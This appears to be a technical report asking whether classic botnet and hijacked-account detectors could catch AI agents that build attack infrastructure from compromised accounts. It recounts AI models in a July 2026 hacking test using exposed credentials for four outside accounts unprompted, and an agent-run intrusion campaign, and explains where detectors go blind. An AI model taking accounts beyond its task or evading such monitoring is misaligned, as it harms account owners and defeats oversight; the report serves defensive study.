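# Detecting AI agents that build attack infrastructure from compromised accounts

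## What attack infrastructure is and who can see it

Attack infrastructure consists of the machines, accounts and online services that an attacker uses to prepare, run and hide an attack on a computer system. An attacker who connected to a victim straight from a home computer would be easy to trace and block, so attackers put other systems in between. They rent some of these systems or register them under false names. Others belong to strangers, such as a home router, a small firm's web server, or a developer's account on GitHub (a site where programmers store and share code). A compromised account is a real user's account or access key that someone uses without permission. It makes good infrastructure because it comes with the history and reputation its owner built up.

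Attackers worked this way long before language models existed, and security researchers have built detectors for hijacked accounts and for botnets, which are networks of infected machines under one operator's control. More recently, AI systems have begun to do some of this work. After the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models, OpenAI (2026) found that its models had used one outside account as a relay and staging path and another to store data. Whether the older detectors can catch an AI agent doing this depends first on who can see it.

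### How attackers obtain and arrange resources

Most of the vocabulary comes from MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attacker behaviour that the American non-profit MITRE maintains. It sorts behaviour into tactics (what the attacker wants to achieve) and techniques (how). The current version, dated 13 October 2026 (MITRE ATT&CK, *Updates*, 2026), has 15 tactics and 227 techniques for business networks. One tactic, Resource Development, covers whatever attackers create, buy or steal to support an operation.

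Within that tactic, MITRE separates resources that attackers set up or pay for from resources that they take from others. According to MITRE ATT&CK's *Acquire Infrastructure*, the espionage group Turla created its own Dropbox and GitHub accounts to control infected machines and steal documents. If Turla had broken into other people's accounts instead, the traffic to those sites might have looked the same, but MITRE would classify the activity under a different technique. Defenders would also face a different problem, because a hijacked account has a history that the platform can compare with its current activity, and an innocent owner who loses access if the platform suspends it.

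Three techniques cover most of what follows:

- **Compromise Accounts.** The attacker takes over a social media, email or cloud account. In MITRE ATT&CK's *Compromise Accounts* (2020) the catalogue's editors list the usual routes, among them phishing, buying stolen passwords, trying passwords that leaked from other sites, and paying insiders. A cloud account is the most versatile prize, since its holder can store files in it, rent servers through it or send bulk messages from it.
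- **Compromise Infrastructure.** The attacker takes over someone else's technical resources. MITRE has eight sub-types, which run from internet domains and servers to home routers and whole botnets. One of them, web services, covers an attacker who seizes a legitimate user's access to a site such as GitHub or Dropbox and runs part of an operation from it.
- **Stage Capabilities.** The attacker places tools where the operation will need them. According to MITRE ATT&CK's *Stage Capabilities* (2021), the place may be a rented server, a hijacked one, or a public site such as GitHub or Pastebin, where anyone can post text.

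The techniques overlap. A stolen Dropbox login fits the cloud-account and web-service entries equally well, so two analysts can file the same event under different techniques, and a count of either technique alone will miss cases.

In its entries for compromised accounts and for staging, MITRE warns that much of the activity happens "outside the visibility of the target organization", and MITRE ATT&CK's *Detection of Cloud Accounts* (2025) repeats the warning for cloud accounts. MITRE advises defenders to watch for later stages, when the attacker first gets into the target's network or starts to move data out. MITRE ATT&CK's *Compromise Infrastructure* (2020) adds that defenders can scan the internet for servers whose certificates or responses match known attack software. This works for a hijacked server but does little for a hijacked Dropbox account, because a scanner reaches only Dropbox's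 own machines, which respond the same way whoever controls the account. MITRE gives no figures for any of this and relies on practitioners' judgement, but the reasoning is hard to dispute, since a company has no access to the login records of a stranger's GitHub account.

### The working parts

Command-and-control, or C2, is the channel an attacker uses to send instructions to compromised systems and receive results. MITRE ATT&CK catalogues one set of intrusions into Indian critical infrastructure in which the attackers ran this channel through hijacked video recorders and internet cameras.

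Staging means placing tools or stolen data on an intermediate system for later use. For example, an attacker might upload a program to a hijacked storage account so that a victim's machine can download it the next day. A relay is an intermediate system that forwards traffic, making the traffic appear to come from the relay. If the relay is a hijacked home router, the target's logs show the IP address of a household unaware of the attack.

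A dead drop is a public or shared page, file or repository where one party leaves data for another to collect. The banking malware Metamorfo, for example, found the names of its command-and-control (C2) servers on YouTube. MITRE uses the narrower term "dead drop resolver" for a page that holds only a pointer to the real C2 server. MITRE ATT&CK's *Web Service* (2020) explains that machines in an ordinary office already make encrypted connections to YouTube and Google all day, so one more visit hardly stands out. The attacker can also edit the pointer whenever defenders find a server. In one campaign, the group APT41 kept updating its posts on two technical forums for this purpose.

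An AI agent is a language model that acts through tools, reads the results and chooses its next step. A coding assistant that edits a file, runs the tests, reads the error message and tries a different edit is an agent, but a chatbot that only answers questions is not. The software around the model that gives it tools and instructions and runs its actions is called the harness, and security writers often call it scaffolding. Claude Code, the coding tool from the AI company Anthropic, is an example of a harness.

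### Advice, direction and initiative

AI can enter an attack in three ways, which leave different traces.

A person may use a model for advice and then do the work by hand. Anthropic's *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) covers 832 accounts that the company banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. Most were used to prepare for attacks, with 574 (69%) using the model to develop capabilities, nearly always malware. Only 54 (6.5%) used it for lateral movement, the step from one machine to others inside a breached network. These percentages may not hold for attackers in general, because they cover only accounts that Anthropic caught and could describe in detail. Although 80% of the accounts misused Claude Code, an agentic tool, many of their users apparently had it write code that they then ran themselves, so the choice of product doesn't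 show whether the model or the person carried out the work.

A person may instead direct an agent that carries out the attack. The standard example is GTG-1002, Anthropic's label for a group it judged to be Chinese and state-sponsored. According to an Institute for AI Policy and Strategy report on detecting such agents (Mittelsteadt, Kraprayoon and colleagues, 2026), the group used Claude Code against around thirty organisations and automated some 80–90% of the operation. Guru and colleagues gave GTG-1002 their maximum risk score, although it used 30 techniques, against a median of 16, and several accounts they rated low-risk used more than 30. GTG-1002 stood out because its harness let the model chain the steps together and decide what to do next. ATT&CK v18, the version they used, had no identifier for that kind of orchestration. MITRE has since added AI-focused techniques, in the October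 2026 release. By the end of that month, attackers no longer had to build their own harness, judging by Google Threat Intelligence Group's *ARTEX and Friends* (2026), which describes intrusions by people using agent frameworks made for security testing.

Finally, an agent may acquire resources that nobody told it to take. In the July 2026 attack, OpenAI had set its models a test of hacking skill, and they went on to use exposed credentials for four accounts on four outside services. ATT&CK fits this case awkwardly because its entries describe what "adversaries" do, and no adversary in the usual sense chose those accounts. NIST, the American standards institute, has planned guidance on responding to "AI Misuse and Malfunction", a title that names the two problems separately.

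Someone who directs an agent to break into accounts normally has to ask for it, more or less openly, in the instructions, so a monitor can look for bad intent there. When an agent takes an account on its own initiative, the instructions contain no such request, and the monitor has to examine the agent's actions instead. A single campaign could also involve both. For example, a criminal might order an attack on one company and never learn that the agent took over a third party's account along the way. It therefore makes more sense to ask who chose each resource than to classify whole campaigns as one type or the other.

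### Four observation points

No single party sees an operation of this kind from end to end. Four of them hold useful records.

| Observation point | What it can record | What it usually lacks |
|---|---|---|
| The target | Connections to its systems, logins, programs run, files copied | Where traffic came from before the last relay, and how the attacker got that relay |
| The platform whose accounts the attacker misuses | Logins with address and device, uploads, changes of settings, the account's past behaviour | What happens at the target, and whether a person or a model controls the session |
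| The network operator | Which addresses exchanged traffic, when and how much; often the domain names they looked up | The content of encrypted traffic, and the account behind it |
| The model company | Instructions, the model's output, its tool calls and the results that came back | Anything done with another company's model, or with a model on the attacker's own hardware |

Suppose an agent logs in to a hijacked GitHub account and uploads a tool, which a machine at the target later downloads. GitHub can see a login from an unfamiliar address, followed by an upload. The internet provider sees an encrypted connection to a very popular site. The target can see a program fetching a file from GitHub, which programs on developers' machines do constantly. Only the company that runs the model could see how these steps connect, and only if a person or an automated system there is monitoring the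 agent's activity.

Mittelsteadt and colleagues divide the work in a similar way. They argue that model and cloud providers are uniquely placed to see activity when someone calls a model or service, and that network operators are best placed to see it arrive. They also assign activity on individual machines to network operators, so they seem to mean anyone who runs a network, including the target. A provider that only carries traffic sees much less.

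They also expect the model company to see less of each operation in the future. Anthropic could piece GTG-1002 together because so much of the operation ran through its own product. In another campaign they cite, the attackers used the open model DeepSeek for reconnaissance and kept Claude for the harder steps, so Anthropic saw only part of the operation. Splitting work this way leaves each provider with less evidence, though any claim about how common it will become is a forecast.

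### Detection rates and rare events

Three numbers measure how well a detector works. The detection rate is the share of compromised accounts that it flags. The false-positive rate is the share of harmless accounts that it flags. Precision is the share of its alerts that are correct, and of the three it most directly affects an analyst working through a queue of alerts.

A detector can have a high detection rate and a low false-positive rate but still have low precision. Suppose a platform has 1,000,000 accounts, of which 100 are compromised, and its detector has a 95% detection rate and a 0.1% false-positive rate. The detector flags 95 of the compromised accounts and about 1,000 of the 999,900 harmless ones. Only 95 of the roughly 1,095 alerts are correct, so precision is a little under 9%.

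In general, if p is the share of accounts that are compromised, d the detection rate and f the false-positive rate,

precision = dp / (dp + f(1 − p)).

When p is tiny, precision depends mostly on f. In the example, a perfect detection rate would raise precision only from 8.7% to 9.1%, while cutting the false-positive rate tenfold, to 0.01%, would raise it to about 49%. For nine in ten alerts to be correct, the detector could flag only about one harmless account in 95,000.

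The same formula explains why laboratory results can mislead. Researchers often test detectors on data in which bad cases are far more common than in real life. On a test set with equal numbers of compromised and harmless accounts, this detector, unchanged, would reach a precision of 99.9%. A published precision figure therefore means little without the proportion of bad cases in the test data.

### Malicious, automated, or an AI agent

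Detectors also differ in what they are designed to identify, which may be malicious activity, automated activity, or activity by an AI agent. These properties vary independently. Reading stolen email by hand is malicious but not automated, while running a nightly backup script is automated but harmless. A botnet is both malicious and automated, but its machines follow a fixed programme rather than steps chosen by a language model. A company's own coding agent working in the company's repository is an AI agent, but its activity is legitimate.

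Evidence that activity is automated is easily mistaken for evidence that an AI agent is behind it. Requests at perfectly regular intervals suggest automation, but a simple script produces them as readily as an agent does. Mittelsteadt and colleagues ask separately whether activity is agentic or human-directed, whether the agent is within its authorised boundaries, and whether its behaviour is malicious. They also point out that organisations are deploying more legitimate agents for IT administration, with the same tools and interfaces that an attacking agent would use, so the presence of an agent becomes a weaker sign of trouble each year. The question about authorisation fits the July 2026 case better than the question about malice, because the account's owner had not agreed to the agent's activity, whatever its aim.

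What a detector has to identify depends on who uses it. A platform that wants to protect its customers can lock a compromised account without knowing what took it over. Anyone who wants to count or study agent-run campaigns must also identify the agents, which are rarer than compromised accounts. Suppose agents run 10 of the 100 compromised accounts in the example. With the same error rates as before, a detector that searched all 1,000,000 accounts for agents would find nine or ten of them and raise about 1,000 false alerts, so its precision would be below 1%. If investigators first confirmed which accounts were compromised and ran the detector only on those, its precision would be about 99%, provided that its error rates stayed the same on compromised accounts.

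## Tests of botnet command-and-control detectors

A botnet's operator has to get orders to the infected machines, and defenders can look for the traffic that carries them. Researchers developed the main detection methods from 2007 onwards, well before language models could run an attack. The methods all use network traffic or logs of it, so the target or the network operator can run them. They classify machines and servers rather than user accounts.

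Guofei Gu of Georgia Tech led the work on BotHunter, BotSniffer and BotMiner, three of the earliest systems. All three were designed around the problem that a single suspicious event is weak evidence on its own.

### Matching alerts to an infection sequence

Strangers scan and probe internet-connected machines all day, and most attempts fail. An ordinary intrusion alarm is therefore weak evidence that anyone got in. Gu, Porras and colleagues (2007), in *BotHunter*, dealt with this by collecting all the alarms about one internal machine and checking whether they fit the usual course of an infection:

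1. An outside machine scans the victim.
2. An outside machine sends it an exploit, an input that abuses a software flaw.
3. The victim downloads a program.
4. The victim contacts a C2 server.
5. The victim starts scanning machines elsewhere.

The events may come in a different order, and some may be missing. BotHunter reports an infection if it finds evidence of the exploit and one of the last three events, or of any two of the last three. It applies this rule by adding up weights. An inbound scan adds about 0.09 and each of the last three events about 0.34, because an uninfected machine still receives scans but rarely sends them.

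For the main detection test, Gu and colleagues used a honeynet, a network of decoy machines, at the research institute SRI International. Over three weeks in March and April 2007, the decoys picked up 2,019 infections, and BotHunter detected 1,920 of them (95.1%). Corrupted data accounted for 86% of the misses, so the method's true detection rate may be higher. But the infections were not very varied, since all of them came in through one of two network ports and the resulting alarms fell into roughly 40 patterns.

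Gu and colleagues tested BotHunter for false alarms in a different setting, the network of Georgia Tech's College of Computing. Its sensors raised about 2.6 million separate warnings in four months, which the program reduced to 98 infection reports, less than one a day. Ordinary use of mail and file servers explained 60 of them. The researchers lacked full traffic recordings for the other 38 and cautiously counted all 98 as false. In a second trial, on an SRI laboratory network with about 130 active addresses, BotHunter produced one report in ten days. It was also false, because a large file transfer happened to contain bytes that matched an exploit pattern, and the program combined this with a download of Windows software.

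These results don't combine into a precision figure, because the decoy network supplied only infections and nobody knew how many machines on the campus were really infected. The campus trial does show that requiring several kinds of evidence can cut millions of warnings to a number one person can read.

The method also depends on timing. With a four-minute window, BotHunter split one slow laboratory infection into two reports, and lengthening the window to ten minutes combined them. Gu and colleagues acknowledged that a bot could lie dormant until the program had discarded the evidence of how it arrived.

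### Grouping machines that behave alike

Gu, Zhang and Lee (2008), in *BotSniffer*, looked at what infected machines did when given commands, rather than how they became infected. If an operator tells fifty bots to scan a network, they all start at about the same time. Fifty people connected to the same chat server hardly ever act in such close coordination.

BotSniffer groups all machines that connect to the same server address and port. In each time window, it checks whether an unusually large share of the group, for example more than half, scans or sends spam. Gu and colleagues call this a dense response crowd. A variant for text messages checks whether most of them are similar.

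One dense crowd might be a coincidence, so the program keeps a running score. Let θ₁ be the probability of a dense crowd if the group is a botnet, and θ₀ the probability if it is not. The score starts at zero. A dense crowd changes it by ln(θ₁/θ₀), which is positive, and a sparse one by ln((1 − θ₁)/(1 − θ₀)), which is negative. If α is the false-positive rate that the operator of the detector will accept, and β the acceptable rate of missed botnets, then

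- the program raises an alert when the score reaches ln((1 − β)/α), and
- it clears the group when the score falls to ln(β/(1 − α)).

Gu and colleagues set α to 0.5% and β to 1%, which puts the two limits at about 5.3 and −4.6. With illustrative values of 0.8 for θ₁ and 0.15 for θ₀, a dense crowd adds about 1.67 to the score and a sparse one subtracts about 1.45. Four dense crowds in a row would trigger an alert, and four sparse ones would clear the group. The error rates α and β hold only if the crowds are independent of each other and the values of θ₁ and θ₀ are about right.

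BotSniffer detected all eight botnets in its test set. Only three were recorded in the wild. The researchers made the other five by running modified copies of known bots in virtual machines or by writing small web-controlled botnets from published descriptions. They measured false alarms on campus traffic, including about 189 days of Internet Relay Chat (IRC), the group chat system through which many botnets received commands at the time. BotSniffer wrongly flagged 11 of the 6,848 servers in the chat recordings, or 0.16%. All 11 came from an extra test meant for cases with only one local machine to watch. In one of them, several people in a chat channel had been sending each other rows of "@" signs. The group tests raised no false alarms on the chat recordings or on five shorter recordings of all campus traffic.

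BotSniffer needs a server that the bots have in common, which a peer-to-peer botnet, whose machines pass orders among themselves, doesn't have. Gu, Perdisci and colleagues (2008), in *BotMiner*, removed that requirement by comparing the shape of the traffic instead of its destination. For each machine and each server it contacts, BotMiner takes a day of traffic and measures four features:

- connections per hour,
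- packets (the small units in which data travels) per connection,
- average bytes per packet,
- average bytes per second.

The detector sorts the values of each feature into 13 ranges and counts how many fall into each, which turns the day's traffic into a list of 52 numbers. A clustering algorithm then groups similar lists. To save time, it first forms rough groups using only the mean and variance of each feature, then clusters within those groups using all 52 numbers. Two bots that report to different servers can still end up in the same cluster.

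Separately, BotMiner clusters machines by what they appear to be doing wrong, such as scanning the same port or downloading the same program. Neither clustering is reliable alone. Plenty of harmless programs produce similar traffic, and the activity sensors are deliberately loose, to the point of logging every download of a Windows program. The final step compares the two. For an activity cluster A and a communication cluster C, it computes

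overlap = |A ∩ C| / |A ∪ C|,

the number of machines in both clusters divided by the number in at least one. Suppose, purely as an illustration, that machines 1 to 5 scan the same port and machines 2 to 6 have the same traffic pattern. Four machines are in both clusters and six in at least one, so the overlap is about 0.67, and machines 2 to 5 each have that amount added to their score. Machine 1 gains nothing from this pair, because it scans but doesn't communicate like the others. Overlap between two different kinds of bad activity also counts.

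Gu and colleagues tested BotMiner by mixing recorded traffic from eight botnets, one at a time, into a day of campus traffic. BotMiner found every bot in six of the botnets, 258 of 259 in another, and three of four in the last. On ten days of campus traffic without added botnets, it wrongly flagged between 0 and 1% of active machines each day, for a total of 37 flags.

Two features of the test favor BotMiner. The recordings of the three largest botnets, which had 354 of the 374 bots, lacked the malicious activity that the second clustering needs. Gu and colleagues assumed that BotMiner would have detected this activity, partly because they had seen it when they ran two of the bots separately. For those botnets, the test mainly shows that the traffic clustering works. The share of infected machines was also high. In a typical run, the researchers planted four bots among about 640 machines,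 and BotMiner flagged all four and two uninfected machines, a precision of 67%. If one machine in 10,000 were infected, the same error rates would give a precision of about 3%.

BotMiner also excludes attacks in which the operator gives each compromised machine its own orders over its own channel. Gu and colleagues define a botnet as a coordinated group, so they count these machines as separate infections. They thought operators were unlikely to use a botnet this way because it would take so much extra work.

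### Domain names generated by malware

If a botnet's machines all look up one domain name to find their C2 server, defenders can disable the botnet by blocking or seizing that name. Some malware avoids this with a domain generation algorithm (DGA), which computes a long list of names from an input available to both the malware and its operator, such as the date. The operator registers one or two names on the list, and each infected machine tries one after another until it gets an answer. One version of the Conficker worm generated 50,000 names a day and tried 500 of them.

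Nearly all of those attempts fail because nobody has registered the names. *From Throw-Away Traffic to Bots* (Antonakakis, Perdisci and colleagues, 2012) describes Pleiades, a detector that uses these failures. Pleiades collects failed lookups for a day and groups the names twice, first by similarity in length, randomness and letter frequencies, then by which machines tried to look them up. It keeps groups that appear both times, which removes many accidental resemblances, such as similar typing errors by unrelated people. A classifier then checks whether each group matches a known algorithm. If a group matches none and doesn't resemble popular legitimate names, Pleiades attributes it to a new algorithm.

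Antonakakis and colleagues first tested the classifier on names from four known malware families and on popular website names. Given ten names at a time, it recognised 99.7% of cases with a false-positive rate of 0.1%. Given five, it did somewhat worse, and its false-positive rate reached 1.4% for one family.

They then ran Pleiades for 15 months, from November 2010 to January 2012, on lookups at a large North American internet provider that served over two million machines a day. It found 12 algorithms it had not been trained on. Six belonged to known malware, and the researchers could not link the other six to any. On the day Pleiades discovered an algorithm, an average of only 32 infected machines were using it. This is stronger evidence than most botnet research offers, since the traffic was real and nobody had planted the infections. The overall detection rate is still unknown, because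 no one can count the algorithms Pleiades missed.

Picking out the one live C2 domain was harder, because a single name contains much less information than a set of ten. Pleiades uses a hidden Markov model, a statistical model of which characters tend to follow which, and applies it to each name that an infected machine looked up successfully. At a false-positive rate of 1%, the model caught nearly all the names generated by two malware families, 93% for a third, and 78%, 21% and 16% for the other three. Pleiades runs this test only on machines it has already flagged, so even a 1% false-positive rate leaves a short list for an analyst to check.

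### Regular contact with a server

Many bots contact their server at intervals to check for new commands, a pattern researchers call beaconing. A timer in the software sets the interval, so the contacts can be far more regular than a person's browsing.

The simplest measure of regularity is the standard deviation of the gaps between contacts, divided by their mean. Take two series of gaps in seconds, both invented for illustration:

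| Gaps between contacts | Mean | Standard deviation | Standard deviation ÷ mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60, 61, 59, 60 | 60 | 0.7 | about 1% |
| 4, 95, 11, 240 | 87.5 | 95 | about 109% |

The first series looks like a timer, and the second could be a person browsing a website. Four gaps are far too few for a real decision.

BotSniffer (Gu, Zhang and Lee) points out that this measure fails when a bot makes more than one request per visit. Suppose a bot contacts its server exactly once a minute and sends three requests a second apart. The gaps between requests repeat as 1, 1 and 58 seconds. Their mean is 20 seconds and their standard deviation is about 27, so the ratio is 134%, and the measure rates a perfectly regular bot as less regular than the person in the table.

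Autocorrelation handles this better. The detector turns the traffic into a series X(t), for example the number of requests in each second, and compares the series with a copy of itself shifted by d seconds:

R(d) = Σ (X(t) − μ)(X(t − d) − μ) / Σ (X(t) − μ)²,

where μ is the mean of the series. For the bot with three requests a minute, R is close to 1 at a shift of 60 seconds, because each burst lands on top of the next one. Some random traffic in between lowers the peak without removing it. In Gu, Zhang and Lee's own test, autocorrelation detected a bot that called in every five minutes, but failed on one that waited a random time before each contact. The group method caught both botnets, since the machines still carried out their orders together. Autocorrelation also raised more false alarms than the group method did.

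Those false alarms come from harmless software that also beacons, such as programs checking for updates, mail clients asking for new messages, and monitoring tools reporting that a machine is still running. *BAYWATCH* (Hu, Jang and colleagues, 2016) deals mostly with this problem. Its system passes traffic through eight filtering steps that remove legitimate beacons and leave a smaller set of cases for people to investigate. Hu and colleagues ran it on five months of web traffic logs from a company with more than 130,000 devices. The logs held over 30 billion events, roughly 200 million a day, and at that scale a regularity test can only be a first step. Hu and colleagues concluded that the system reliably exposed malicious beaconing that ordinary security tools might overlook.

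A later system, *MORTON* (Daihes, Tzaban and colleagues, 2020), searches a company's domain lookups for routine contact with host names that already have a bad reputation, and uses signal processing and a neural network to decide which machines are compromised. In a synthetic experiment, its accuracy was comparable to that of earlier beacon detectors. Requiring a bad reputation should filter out most software update checks, but the detector would then miss a bot that takes its orders from a page on GitHub.

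### Flow records and encrypted traffic

Full recordings of traffic are bulky and private, and few network operators will share them with researchers. Flow records are much easier to get. A flow record lists who connected to whom, when and for how long, and how many packets and bytes went each way, but not the content. Many routers already produce them, often in a format called NetFlow. The flow-recording tool that Gu and colleagues wrote for BotMiner stored a day of campus traffic in 1 gigabyte or less.

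Bilge, Balzarotti and colleagues (2012) chose NetFlow for that reason in *DISCLOSURE*. They wanted to detect botnets across very large networks, where raw traffic is generally unavailable and would also be too much to process in real time. Unlike BotHunter and BotMiner, DISCLOSURE tries to identify the C2 servers rather than the infected machines. A server that many infected machines contact has more traffic to analyse than any one of them, and blocking it helps all of those machines.

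Encryption has little effect on detectors that use flow records, which contain no content, but it affects detectors that read content more. BotHunter relies partly on signatures, which are known strings of bytes that encryption would scramble. BotSniffer needs readable text to compare chat messages, but not to check for simultaneous scanning or spamming.

*CoCoSpot* provides the best direct figure for encrypted C2. It recognises a botnet's channel by the lengths of successive messages, the protocol that carries them and differences in how they encode data. A bot that always sends a short greeting, receives a medium-sized reply and then sends a long report produces much the same series of lengths with or without encryption. The method recognised more than 88% of over 87,000 C2 connections from more than 20 botnets, with a false-positive rate below 0.1%. This result applies to botnets whose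 traffic the researchers had already labelled. An operator who wrote a new protocol would produce a different series of lengths, and the detector would need new examples.

A detector trained on examples may also do worse on a network that differs from the one the examples came from. This happened in the live trial of Pleiades. Its examples of harmless names were popular websites, but the internet provider's customers also used Chrome, which tested the connection each time it started by looking up three random-looking names. Pleiades reported these lookups as a variant of the Bobax malware, and the researchers had to add them to the harmless examples. Over the 15 months they found five kinds of false discovery, most of which lasted only a few days. BotHunter's campus trial had a similar problem with mail servers, which the decoy network did not have.

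Pleiades achieved a 0.1% error rate on its test data, but its live trial is the better guide to how it performs elsewhere. A fair test of any such detector would involve training it on one network and measuring its performance on another, with the detection threshold fixed beforehand.

### Command-and-control over public web services

All the methods described so far work best when the C2 server is used only for C2. Attackers exploited this limitation long before AI agents by using dead drops on popular websites. MITRE's catalogue lists real cases, but a list of cases can't show how common the practice was.

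Blocking the domain is a poor response when C2 runs through a legitimate platform. A company loses nothing by blocking a dedicated C2 domain, which its employees have no reason to visit, but a software company that blocked GitHub would stop its own work. Lists of bad domains don't help either, because the platform rightly has a good reputation. Network defenders usually can't block only the offending page or account, because encryption hides which page a machine has requested, and only the platform can remove the page or lock the account.

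Early detectors skipped popular sites, which made it easier for attackers to hide command traffic there. To save computing time, BotMiner ignored all traffic to the 100 most popular websites in the United States and the 100 most popular worldwide. Gu and colleagues recognized the danger and replied that the list was optional. In their tests, the list removed only about 1 to 3% of what remained after BotMiner had discarded internal and incomplete connections, so dropping it would have added little work in 2007. The share would be much larger in an office that keeps its mail, documents and code on a few large cloud platforms, and the detector would also have to distinguish a bot's visits to those platforms from everyone else's.

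How much the website hides depends on what the attacker uses it for. Gu and colleagues argued that if a bot uses Google only to look up a pointer to a separate server, its connection to that server is no less visible than before, and BotMiner can cluster it. This argument seems right for the dead drop resolvers described above. It fails when the bot both receives its orders and returns its results through the platform, because there is no second connection to detect.

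Antonakakis and colleagues recount that the Torpig malware used one letter from the most popular search on Twitter to generate the day's domain name. The botnet's operator needed no account or page on Twitter, so Twitter had nothing to remove. But Torpig still had to look up that domain and connect to it, which left traces that a network operator could find.

Botnets were hard to shut down even when they used their own servers. Pleiades tracked one, BankPatch, whose operators moved their active servers to new networks every few weeks while a European emergency response team spent months taking over their domain names. When the command channel runs through somebody's account on a public platform, a defender outside the platform has no domain names to take over and can do little beyond reporting the account.

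### What each method assumes

None of the tests above involved an AI agent. The most recent, MORTON's, dates from 2020, and the botnets in the others ran fixed programs that responded to a fixed set of commands. The tests are good evidence about traffic from such software but only indirect evidence about anything else. In 2026, Mittelsteadt and colleagues described knowledge of the signatures and behaviour of attacking agents as "almost entirely lacking".

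The detectors can still be compared by the attacker activity they need to observe. Most would have very little to detect if an agent took over two or three accounts and used each once, though incident records are needed to establish whether agents behave that way.

| Method | Many similar machines | Repeated contact | Stable destination | Known sequence or pattern |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Infection sequence (BotHunter) | No, one is enough | No | No | Yes, the five events, close together in time |
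| Grouping by shared server (BotSniffer) | Yes, for the group tests | Yes, several rounds of activity | Yes, the same address and port | No, but the machines must respond together |
| Two clusterings (BotMiner) | Yes, at least two | Yes, enough in a day to form a pattern | No | No, but the machines must resemble each other |
| Generated domain names (Pleiades) | Yes, to discover a new algorithm | Yes, many failed lookups | No | Yes, names with a common style |
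| Beacon detection (BAYWATCH) | No, one is enough | Yes, at fairly regular intervals | Usually | No |
| Message lengths (CoCoSpot) | No, one connection can be enough | No | No | Yes, the traffic of a botnet already studied |

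## Studies of compromised-account detection on large platforms

Platforms can search for hijacked accounts using their own records of logins and activity. Between 2013 and 2015, researchers published three detectors that use such records and tested them on Twitter, Facebook, Instagram and a large webmail service. COMPA looks for behavior that differs from an account's past behavior, SynchroTrap for accounts that act similarly at about the same time, and EvilCohort for accounts that attackers access from the same set of IP addresses.

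### A break from the account's own past

In *COMPA*, Egele, Stringhini and colleagues (2013) assumed that people use their accounts in habitual ways. Their program builds a profile from at least ten past messages. It records the hour, the app that sent the message, the language, the topic, the websites in any links and the people the user addresses. On Facebook it also checks whether those people belong to the same local network. It then scores each feature of a new message from 0 (usual) to 1 (never seen before).

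If a user has written 12 messages in English and 9 in German, the average is 10.5 per language. A new message in English scores 0, because the user's English count is at or above that average. A message in Russian, which the user has never written in, scores 1. A message in German scores 1 minus German's share of past messages, or 1 − 9/21 ≈ 0.57. COMPA computes a weighted sum of the scores for all features, such as language and topic, and treats the message as breaking the user's profile if the sum exceeds a threshold. On Twitter, the app used to send the message had by far the largest weight, 3.3 against 0.39 for the topic. An intruder can choose a plausible hour or language, but Twitter attaches the app's name to the message.

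People also change their habits, so one odd message proves little. COMPA therefore looks for groups of messages, sent within the same hour, that share four consecutive words or a link. It flags every account in a group of n messages if the share that break their senders' profiles exceeds

max(0.1, 0.82 − 0.005n).

In a group of ten, more than 77% of the messages must break profile. This threshold falls to 32% for a group of 100 and 10% for very large groups.

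Egele and colleagues ran COMPA on 1.4 billion tweets, a 10% sample of public messages over three months of 2011. Grouping tweets by text flagged 343,229 accounts, of which the researchers judged 12,382 (3.6%) to be false positives. Because 3.6% is a share of the flagged accounts, it corresponds to a precision of 96.4% and is a poor guide to the false-positive rate. Their reported total of 383,613 compromised accounts adds the correct detections from grouping by text and by link, so it counts an account twice if both methods found it.

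The researchers checked only samples by hand, but later data support their judgement. Three months later, 24% of the suspicious messages were still online, compared with 82% of messages from groups that COMPA had classified as harmless. Yet 96% of the accounts behind the suspicious messages still existed. This is consistent with the owners or Twitter cleaning up after a hijacking, since Twitter could have suspended the accounts if they were fake.

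In *Towards Detecting Compromised Accounts on Social Networks* (2015), Egele, Stringhini and colleagues tested COMPA without the grouping step. For 4% of 64,368 randomly chosen Twitter users, the most recent message deviated from the user's behavioral profile, and the researchers found nothing malicious in these messages. They considered this rate far too high for practical use. In the earlier example of a million accounts, 100 of them compromised, it would produce about 40,000 false alerts, and precision could not exceed 0.25%.

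Single-account detection worked better for companies and news organisations. For 28 of 78 such accounts, none of the last 100 messages broke the account's profile. COMPA also flagged four real hijackings, including the one in 2013 when the Associated Press account falsely reported an explosion at the White House. The agency's staff normally posted through a publishing tool and included a link, while the intruder used Twitter's website and included none. The researchers had set the threshold so that COMPA would catch these four hijackings, which weakens them as evidence. But for The Guardian's account, 47 of 100 ordinary messages broke the profile. Egele and colleagues suspected that several people ran it, each with their own habits, which COMPA cannot model.

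### Accounts acting in step

Cao, Yang and colleagues (2014), in *Uncovering Large Groups of Active Malicious Accounts in Online Social Networks*, describe SynchroTrap, which they deployed at Facebook and Instagram. It records each action as a user, a time and an object, such as the address the user connected from or the page the user liked. Two users' actions match if they involve the same object and occur close together in time, for example within an hour.

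SynchroTrap measures how similar two users are by applying BotMiner's overlap ratio to their actions instead of to clusters of machines. It links every pair whose similarity is above a chosen threshold and treats each connected set of users as a possible campaign. Facebook's security team discarded sets of fewer than 200 accounts because almost every account in the larger sets turned out to be malicious.

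In August 2013 the system found 1,156 campaigns with more than two million accounts. Facebook's specialists inspected random samples and confirmed that 99.0% to 100% of the sampled accounts were malicious, depending on the type of action. About 1.9 million of the accounts had escaped Facebook's other detectors. This is the best evidence of the three because the system ran live on one of the world's largest platforms. However, Cao and colleagues could not say how many malicious accounts it missed.

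"Malicious" here includes both fake and stolen accounts. Cao and colleagues give a breakdown for only one category, accounts promoting rogue apps, where 29% were fake and attackers had gained control of 64% through malware or trickery. They think malicious accounts act together partly for economic reasons, since an attacker has a limited number of machines and often a customer who has paid for a certain number of followers by a set date.

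### Accounts reached from the same addresses

The simplest way to use login IP addresses is to count how many each account uses. In *EvilCohort*, Stringhini, Mourlanne and colleagues (2015) tried this on a day of email from 21 million webmail accounts. When they flagged every account that had sent mail from ten or more IP addresses, 32% of the flags were wrong, because many people connect from home, the office and their phones.

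EvilCohort asks instead whether several accounts share the same addresses. Consider five accounts over one day:

| Account | Addresses that used it | What is happening |
|---|---|---|
| A | A's home, 1, 2, 3 | A botnet is using the account |
| B | B's home, 1, 2, 3 | The same botnet |
| C | C's home, 2, 3, 4 | The same botnet |
| D | D's home, office, phone | Only the owner is using it |
| E | E's home, 9 | An intruder borrowed it once |

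1. The program drops accounts with few addresses. With a minimum of three, E goes.
2. It links each remaining pair by the number of addresses they share. A and B share three, A and C share two, and B and C share two. D shares none.
3. It looks for groups with unusually strong links inside them, using a measure called modularity.

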